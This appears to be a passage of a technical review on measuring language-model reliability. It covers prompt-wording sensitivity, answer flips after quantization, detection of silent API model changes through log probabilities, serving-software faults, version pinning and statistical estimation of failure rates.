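Rewording the grader's instructions can also change a ranking. The *Prompt Lottery* study ranked four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. Each ranking used only 100 examples, so small changes in score could have reversed the order of models of similar ability. In one of the study's dialogue tests, the order never changed.

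A tester can make a language model's grading less sensitive to wording by averaging its scores over several wordings of the grading prompt. On three datasets in one study, the correlation with human scores was 0.42 to 0.49 for the default wording and 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of five wordings. The study didn't compare this average with five runs of a single wording, so some of the gain may come from grading five times rather than from varying the wording.

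### Do larger models and reasoning help?

Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones were more consistent across wordings, and every size became more accurate and consistent on average when it reasoned at length before answering. Other studies found less benefit from size. Kostić and colleagues report that larger models were not consistently more robust. Sadrieh cites an earlier result in which the standard deviation across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat and 15.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model performed better on average.

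Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, help to explain how size can have mixed effects. They translated prompts through a series of languages and back into English to produce different wordings of the same request. They then divided the variation in a model's responses into three shares, which add up to 1:

- the share due to differences in what the user wants;
- the share due to different wordings of the same request;
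- the share that remains when the prompt stays the same.

For the returns assistant, the first share would come from the difference between questions about returns and questions about delivery. Among the five Llama and Gemma models that Kunievsky and Evans tested, the larger ones usually had a higher first share, but the gains were uneven and often modest. They also tended to be more sensitive to wording. Both shares can rise if a model's answers to a fixed prompt become less random.

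There is little evidence on the newest models. GPT-4.1, the newest commercial model in Faghih and colleagues' test, dates from April 2025. The *Prompt Lottery* study claims that newer models have the same problem, citing different scores from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o on some grading tasks. This comparison measures how well the two models agree, so it is weak evidence of how either responds to a reworded prompt.

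### Why would equivalent wordings give different answers?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a vector. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two equivalent prompts, y the token for the correct answer, and g the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability of y changes as the vector moves away from h₀. If the vectors are close together, then

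log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀),

and the size of this difference is at most about ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, the product of the two lengths.

Liu and Chu measured the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts and the length of the gradient in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but the product of the two still rose. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, which leaves room for different answers. In contrast, an image classifier they trained tended to group similar inputs together.

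A high upper limit doesn't show that the actual difference is large. If ‖g‖ is 0.1 and the distance is 70, the limit is 7, but if the difference between the vectors is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation gives no change. A distance of 70 may also be too large for a straight-line approximation, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Their comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. They scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but the language model's vectors can't have been scaled this way if they are 70 apart. Those vectors might simply get longer in later layers.

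Liu and Chu's experiments give some support to the explanation. Within each model family, higher limits were associated with higher scores on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they made the two vectors equal at one layer, sensitivity fell. This shows that the difference in outputs passes through these vectors, but making them equal would bring the outputs closer together whatever caused the difference.

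On the multiple-choice tests, y is the token for the correct option, immediately after the prompt. Liu and Chu therefore study much the same quantity that likelihood scoring uses, and Hua and colleagues consider that method unreliable. Liu and Chu found that the template explained more of the variation in this token's score than the question did in all but two models. One would expect this if templates mainly affect whether a model starts its reply with the option's letter.

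Sadrieh looked for a cause of this sensitivity in training. When he trained models on several wordings of the same tasks, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trained parameters. Ordinary averaging cancelled about a fifth of the update's size. His two methods for resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This is more direct evidence of a cause, because changing the training reduced the sensitivity. The thesis covers four models, and conflicts in training may be only one of several causes.

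Sadrieh also found that the interaction between wording and example accounted for an average of 54% of the per-example variability, and more than 70% on some tasks. A wording that helped with one example often hurt with another. Choosing a single best wording will therefore remove only part of the variability.

### Where the effects are still large

School maths problems produced some of the highest rates of changed answers, at least in small models. *Fragile Reasoning* reports that 28.8% to 45.1% of answers flipped when Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solved 677 GSM8K problems with different names or number formats. Changing number formats had a larger effect than changing names. Faghih and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K problems, and the original result differed from the most common one in only 14% of cases for Llama and 6% for Qwen. The two studies used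 different changes and measures, so the higher figures are not a general error rate for reworded maths.

Changes in wording now appear to matter more than changes in layout. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) tested ten models on maths and multi-step factual questions, using about 11,150 variants of 1,530 original questions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than formatting and reordering changes of similar severity. Wording changes had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of conditions. Some of this difference may come from rewordings that damaged the question, as with Kostić and colleagues' word swaps.

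The evidence on typing errors is less clear. Liu and Chu found that typing errors changed a model's internal vectors more than formatting errors or replacement words did, probably because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens. But the healthcare paper cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did almost as well on medical questions after three character changes as before, so a large change in the vectors doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

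Models are also sensitive to wording in tasks that require judgment. *FRAGILE*, a benchmark from 2026, covers medical triage, legal judgment, moral reasoning and conflicts between roles. It keeps the facts of each case the same but changes the time at which the story is told, the values implied by the narration, or the vividness of the description. These changes often altered the models' decisions. Some of the changed decisions may be defensible, because a vivid account might reasonably make a case seem more urgent to a human reader too.

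## How are changes to the model itself measured?

To measure the effect of a change to the model, a tester gives the old and new versions the same inputs and compares the results item by item. Small changes that the tester makes on purpose are the easiest to study, because the original is still there for comparison. Four kinds are common:

- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 16-bit number has up to 65,536 possible values, and a 4-bit number has 16.
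- Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network, such as whole layers.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples.
- A move to different hardware or software can change the rounding in otherwise identical sums.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 recommends that developers who adapt a network to particular hardware check statistically that it still meets the robustness thresholds from earlier tests. The recommended check takes into account the new arithmetic in each operation and any change in the order of calculations.

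### Equal accuracy, different answers

Developers usually judge a compressed model by its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. The study compared original and compressed versions of models that are now old, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2 points on seven tests, but all except one 8-bit method produced many flips (changes from right to wrong or wrong to right), up to 13.6% of items. On multiple-choice tests, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the flip rates by 20–40%, for example from 10% to between 12% and 14%.

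Harder tests generally had more flips. The 4-bit version of one method flipped 8–16% of results on MMLU, but 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of common sense about physical objects. The method's 8-bit and 4-bit versions flipped 12–30% of results on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

Gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though a random change has more ways to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the most likely option and the next. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. If the original model gets 600 out of 1,000 questions right, about 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If 40% of those 53 change to the correct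 option, 21 become right. Accuracy then falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average log probability of the tokens in a test text, so tokens that become more likely can offset others that become less likely.

Newer work also finds little loss of accuracy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that quantization lowered the accuracy of five models by at most 3.1 points, and that the confidence intervals at different precisions always overlapped. However, this overlap is only weak evidence that accuracy did not change.

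The data used to compress a model can affect its decisions. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied image classifiers converted to 8-bit arithmetic for use on devices. Where conversion preserved accuracy, it still changed 2.4–4.1% of decisions. Conversion software calibrates its rounding on a small set of sample inputs, and two conversions that used different sets of 256 inputs disagreed with each other about as often as a converted model disagreed with the original. The name of a compression method may therefore not be enough to identify the resulting model, though the study did not test generative models.

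Some flips would occur even without compression. In work cited by *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland studied two decision models and counted only the flips beyond those caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or changing the batch size.

Counting flipped answers misses shifts too small to change an answer. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that 4-bit quantization changed only 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images. But the model's scores for "yes" and "no" could still shift towards the scores it gives when the image's content is replaced with an average. This suggests that the compressed model was relying less on the image.

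Distances between output distributions can detect such shifts. Dutta and colleagues recommend the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the flip rate on MMLU. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common at extremely low precision. Total variation avoids this problem. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a result by Almeida Felicio that the flip rate was close to the average total variation in 19 language models. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two options per question, and the probability of option A is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If compression lowers that probability by 0.03 on every question, the total variation is 0.03, and the model's answer changes on the roughly 3% of questions where the probability crosses 50%.

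Whether flips matter at equal accuracy depends on how the model is used. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. But suppose the shop already sends questions about gift cards to its staff because the old model got them wrong. A compressed model that gets these right doesn't help the shop, and the shop is worse off if that model starts to fail on questions about shoes. To test longer text, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the grader, and found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers. *Accuracy is Not Enough* also cites a study in which quantization destroyed a model's safety training while accuracy and perplexity stayed almost the same.

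### How far is a prediction from changing?

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector h, the final hidden state. Each possible token i has its own vector wᵢ, and its score is the dot product wᵢ · h. Rounding the weights in earlier layers moves h. If a tester knew how far h could move before a different token scored highest, they could predict which answers were likely to change.

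Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure called the Token Constraint Bound:

δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, μ is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the output probabilities, measured as a vector length. The square root measures how quickly the probabilities change as h moves. Suppose the returns assistant gives "30" a probability of 90% and "14" a probability of 10%, and their token vectors are a distance of 1 apart. The square root is then 0.127, so with ε = 0.05, h can move by about 0.39.

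The formula for δ limits the change in probabilities only approximately, because it treats the output as a linear function of h. Liu and colleagues describe δ as the largest movement a prediction can withstand before it changes significantly, but δ is not the distance h must move to change which token ranks first. That distance is the first token's lead in score divided by the distance between the two token vectors, or 2.2 in this example. If the two tokens were tied, the slightest movement could change which ranked first, but δ would still be 0.14.

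The experiments, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, show the same difference. On 309 varied prompts, δ had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of token options and −0.40 with the lead of the top score. It tended to be larger when the model was less certain, because no single probability can change much when many tokens share the total. On 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, its correlation with the lead was 0.62, so δ is a reasonable guide to flips only among confident predictions.

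A stable prediction can be wrong. When Liu and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to one school maths problem, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% while δ rose from 8 to 47.

### The share of requests with a different outcome

An operator who replaces one version with another needs a simpler number. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the behavioural drift between versions t and t + 1 as

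D = Pr(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)),

where x is a request drawn from the usage profile and g gives the outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. In practice, the operator estimates D on a fixed set of test requests. If 40 out of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, D is 4%.

Abbas and colleagues point out that some changes may be improvements, so D only identifies requests that need inspection. D also does not detect changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the assistant's answer changes from "30 days" to "14 days", D is zero because both versions answered. The operator can fix this by also scoring correctness or by treating each number of days as a separate outcome.

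*RADE* is a conceptual paper and contains no measurements. Applying D to a stochastic system also requires an allowance for ordinary variation between runs. Let p and q be the old and new shares of right answers to a question, and let D_old and D_new be the disagreement between two runs of the same version. Then

D − ½(D_old + D_new) = (p − q)².

If the share falls from 90% to 70%, D is 34% and the average of the two baselines is 30%, so a 20-point fall raises disagreement by only 4 points. Using the old version alone as the baseline can be misleading. If the share rises from 70% to 90%, D is again 34%, but two runs of the old version disagree 42% of the time, so the model would appear unchanged. A better method is to run each request several times and compare the shares directly.

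### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Customers who rent a model through an online interface may not know that it has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to this problem by comparing ChatGPT's behaviour in March and June. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites their finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

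The main objection is that this result showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. If a test runs each reply directly as code, a correct program fails when the reply puts a sentence of explanation or formatting marks around it. To test the ability to write programs, a tester would extract the code from each reply before running it. Whatever its cause, the change still harmed any company whose software ran the replies unedited.

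The study by Chen and his co-authors is also weak evidence of silent changes. Chishti and colleagues say that the fall happened without any version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study explicitly compared different versions. It shows how much two releases of a product can differ, but is little evidence of how often a supposedly fixed version changes.

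### Watching a single token

Detecting an unannounced change requires frequent tests, which can be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They instead send the prompt "x" repeatedly and request a single token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which contain far more information than the token itself.

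These numbers vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the method compares averages from two periods. Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 in one period and −0.52, −1.40 and −2.35 in the next. The test statistic is the average absolute difference, (0.02 + 0.20 + 0.05)/3 = 0.09. A permutation test then shows how often chance alone would give a larger value.

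To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They did this by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise to the weights, each at several strengths. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that comparing the original with a variant gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

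| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the top two methods overlap considerably, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in overall AUC. The new method was better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test needed about one in sixteen to be removed. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

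Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the same published weights to behave the same way. They found no suspected changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

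The researchers had no independent record of when the models had changed. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and the average log probability had moved by more than 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. This rule is much stricter than the one in the laboratory test, so it would miss many small changes, and the AUC of 0.915 doesn't describe its accuracy. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

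A flagged shift does not show whether the provider changed the model's weights, the instructions it adds to each request, or the hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, as deciding whether the weights have changed, but the other changes can also affect users. A shift also does not show that answers have become worse. In one flagged case, the spelling of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

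The method can also miss changes that matter. A provider could make long answers shorter without affecting the first token, or change only how it handles certain kinds of question. The method also doesn't work on services that don't return log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It is therefore best used as an inexpensive first check, with an alarm prompting fuller tests such as the shop's fifty rewordings.

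### Faults in the serving software

A model can behave differently even though its weights are the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
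- A server misconfiguration sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, sometimes caused the system to discard the most likely token.

The background to the compiler fault shows how arithmetic precision can change a model's behaviour. The models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic corrected the precision problem and removed an earlier workaround, which exposed another fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. That method gave completely wrong results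 for some batch sizes, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages often went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

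Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in question. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the live service. These figures and explanations come from Anthropic, which also says it never reduces quality because of demand.

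An hourly check like the one Chauvin and colleagues propose would probably have missed the routing fault at first. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one of a day's 24 checks does so is only 18%, and one unusual reply would barely change the day's average.

### What pinning a version fixes

Many providers offer a general model name, called an alias, as well as names for specific versions. A customer who uses the alias may get a new model whenever the provider updates the alias. Pinning means requesting a specific version, so that the customer can decide when to switch.

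In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to models after release. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine developers had model names that included a date or other version marker, but only five documented names that customers could pin to a fixed version. Only two published a central list of the version behind each alias.

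Pinning prevents an alias from moving a customer to a newer release. It doesn't remove ordinary variation between runs, and it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's serving faults. A provider may also change safety filters, added instructions or numerical precision without changing the version name. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran individual models. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders verify whether it was serving the model described in its published safety tests.

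The study measured disclosure, not how often models change, so its results do not show that silent updates are common. One researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study also found that stronger guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are using the same files as before. Outputs may still differ if the hardware changes.

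Providers eventually withdraw pinned versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. Customers then have to move to another version, and Chishti and colleagues recommend that they test the new version against their own requirements before switching. Under their proposal, a customer sets a separate threshold for each kind of risk, such as security or output format, and blocks the update if the new version scores below any of them.

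In a small trial with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, database and login code stayed fairly stable between versions, while structured data output often changed. A database function from one model passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that an unannounced change to the service was the cause, but they ran each prompt only three to five times. A model that passes a test in 90% of runs has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs, so a single new failure is weak evidence that the provider changed anything.

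## How is reliability over a stated period estimated?

Engineers estimate reliability over a period from the number of failures they observe and the amount of use in which they observe them. The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a system gets through t units of exposure before its first failure. If T is the exposure up to that failure, then

R(t) = P(T > t).

The failure rate λ is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If λ is constant and failures are independent, reliability over a period t is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses "mean time between failures" for systems that can resume operating after a failure and "mean time to failure" for those that cannot.

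Butler and Finelli derive the same formula from the failure probability of a single input in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each input fails with probability p and K inputs arrive per unit of time, the chance of no failure in time t is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to e^(−Ktp) when p is small. Suppose the returns assistant fails once in 10,000 requests on average and receives 10,000 requests a day. Its mean time between failures is one day, but the chance of a day without failure is only 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. About 26% of days have two or more failures. To have a 99% chance of getting through a day without failure, the assistant would have to fail no more than about once in a million requests.

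The average rate determines these probabilities only if failures are independent. Suppose instead that each server fault causes failures for ten customers before it clears. The assistant still fails on average once in 10,000 requests, but a fault occurs on average only once in ten days, so about 90% of days have no failure.

Uncertainty about the failure rate also affects the chance of failure-free operation. If a tester thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in 5,000 or zero, the average is again one in 10,000, but the chance of a day without failure is 57%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure from all the rates that are plausible given the data. It repeats the calculation for a range of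 prior beliefs and reports a range of answers.

The failure rate can also change over a system's life. Engineers often describe a machine's failure rate with a "bathtub curve", which starts high while builders correct early defects, stays low for most of the machine's life, and rises again as parts wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* applies this curve to AI and treats obsolete algorithms and new patterns in the data as wear. The comparison is loose because software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are present from the beginning. If a model starts to fail more often without being modified, something in its environment must have changed.

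### Days, requests or task-hours

If the shop's traffic doubles to 20,000 requests a day, the chance of a day without failure falls from 37% to 14%, even though the assistant is no more likely to fail on any one request. Calendar time is a good unit for failures that depend on time, such as server outages, but the number of requests is a better unit for wrong answers.

A request can also be too small a unit. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a billing dispute, which may take several exchanges to resolve. If an assistant has a 99% chance of getting each reply right, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten replies without an error. An assessor who counts whole disputes has to decide where each one begins and ends, and whether it is a failure if the customer gives up or the assistant passes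 the case to staff.

Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls as the unit for agents. Hours are misleading if most of the risk falls in a few moments. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that safety-related failures of flight-control systems are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. Similarly, if an agent's main risk is paying the wrong invoice, a ten-hour task with one payment may be no riskier than a one-hour task with one.

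### The mix of requests

A failure rate applies to a particular usage profile, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. Suppose 95% of requests are routine and fail 0.1% of the time, while 5% are complex and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%,

or about 0.6%. If the share of complex requests rises to 15%, the rate becomes 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 10%, or about 1.6%, with no change in the system. For a small shop with 100 requests a day, the chance of a day without failure falls from 55% to 20%.

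Two shops could therefore use the same assistant and have very different failure rates. Zhao argues that reliability is always a property of a system and its users together, since users also differ in what they count as a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite OpenAI's statistics on what people use ChatGPT for as the most comprehensive data of this kind. But an average over all ChatGPT users is unlikely to match any one shop's profile.

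Zhao notes that testers can send failure-prone requests more often than customers do and then reweight the results. In a test of 1,000 requests with the original profile, only 50 would be complex, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. With 500 requests of each kind, weighted by 95% and 5%, the standard error falls to 0.15 points. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate would be about 5%, more than eight times the true figure. The shop can also use the separate rates for each kind to recalculate the total when the mix changes, as long as requests within each kind stay as difficult as before.

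### What a test without failures can prove

If a system passes every test, the tester can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so 2,995 successes in a row support a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At this confidence level, the number of successes needed is about 3 divided by the limit. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same limit.

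A failure rate limit of 0.1% still allows up to ten failures a day in a service that handles 10,000 requests. The shop claims a 99% chance of handling 1,000 requests without giving a wrong return period, which requires a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000. A tester would need about 298,000 successes in a row to support that rate with 95% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. If the tester begins by treating all rates as equally plausible and then observes no failure in a period t₀, the chance of no failure in a further period t is

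R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After the assistant handles 1,000 requests correctly, the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 correctly is only 50%. To reach 99%, it must first handle 99,000 requests correctly. This is a third of the earlier figure because the 99% is a single probability averaged over all the failure rates that remain possible, whereas the earlier calculation required 95% confidence that the failure rate was below a limit. Littlewood and Strigini say that the Bayesian and classical approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the tester starts with very strong beliefs.

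### When the same number of successes proves less

Tests provide less evidence when their results depend on one another. Suppose the 2,995 requests come from 599 conversations of five requests each, and the requests in a conversation always succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 599 independent results, which support a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use make an agent's results depend on what it did before.

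Graders make mistakes too. If a grader detects only half of all failures, 2,995 passes support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a wrong return period in a polished reply, no number of passes can show how rare that kind is. If it wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, even a perfect assistant would have only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

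The tests may also differ from ordinary use. Suppose an upgrade eliminates failures on routine requests but leaves the failure rate on complex ones at 10%. The assistant would pass every routine test but still fail 0.5% of requests under the original profile. A benchmark of difficult problems would instead overstate the failure rate. Zhao compares such benchmarks to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres to find weaknesses. These benchmarks help find faults but do not show how often those faults will affect a particular user.

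### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far lower than testing can demonstrate. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

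Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini's formula also implies that testing would take too long, since testers must see a billion hours without failure before they can give the system an even chance of running for another billion.

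The problem is less severe for systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a test time of 16 days. They saw little use for this in aviation, where a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second and testers also have to check every answer. A text assistant is easier to test because many copies can run at once, so the shop could manage 298,000 runs. But a service with a million requests a day would need about 109 billion correct test answers in a row to show a 99% chance of a year without failure.

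Engineers have tried to avoid this limit by combining several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model also often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often this happens.

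A developer's past success is also limited evidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11/12 chance of success. The remaining 1/12 chance of falling short is far too high for an aircraft. They also consider mathematical proofs, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

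Their argument is that very high software reliability is hard to establish in advance, not that it is impossible to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from years of operation with many copies. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests can establish an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, though not one as low as aircraft require. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

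### Repeated failures and reliability growth

Most deployed systems keep running after a failure, so engineers can study a series of failures. Recurrent-event models describe the series with a failure rate that may change over time. In the most common model, the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, the expected number of failures in a short interval is the current rate multiplied by the exposure in that interval, and the number of failures in one interval does not affect the number in the next.

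That last condition doesn't always hold. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into a self-driving car's modules for detecting objects and estimating its position. A model in which an error in one module raised the error rate in others fitted the results better than separate models for each module.

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as developers correct faults. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate after time t is θ₂/(1 + θ₁θ₂t), where θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ determines how fast it falls. If the assistant starts with ten failures a week and θ₁ is 0.1, the rate is five a week after one week and one a week after nine weeks. The model predicts about 23 failures in those nine weeks. The total rises without limit, whereas in the Gompertz and Weibull models it approaches a ceiling.

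Reliability growth usually slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time was almost 12 times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but the estimated mean time to failure was only 3.6 times as long. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years or so. Removing 100 such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2, so the number of faults fixed is a poor measure of reliability.

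Reliability growth models can't overcome the limits on testing. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experimental program and extended the trend to the level required for flight control. The developers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

The people who build these models usually assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure can show that it hasn't. The risk is greater with a language model, because retraining it or changing its prompt can affect any of its answers. Pan and colleagues treat each such change, including any update a system makes to itself, as a repair and recommend comparing the failure record before and after it.

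### Disengagements of self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report both mileage and disengagements. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the test driver needs to take over for safety. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019, vehicle by vehicle. Pan and colleagues grouped the same 479 disengagements by company and month, and fitted the model

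expected disengagements = miles × e^(α + βt),

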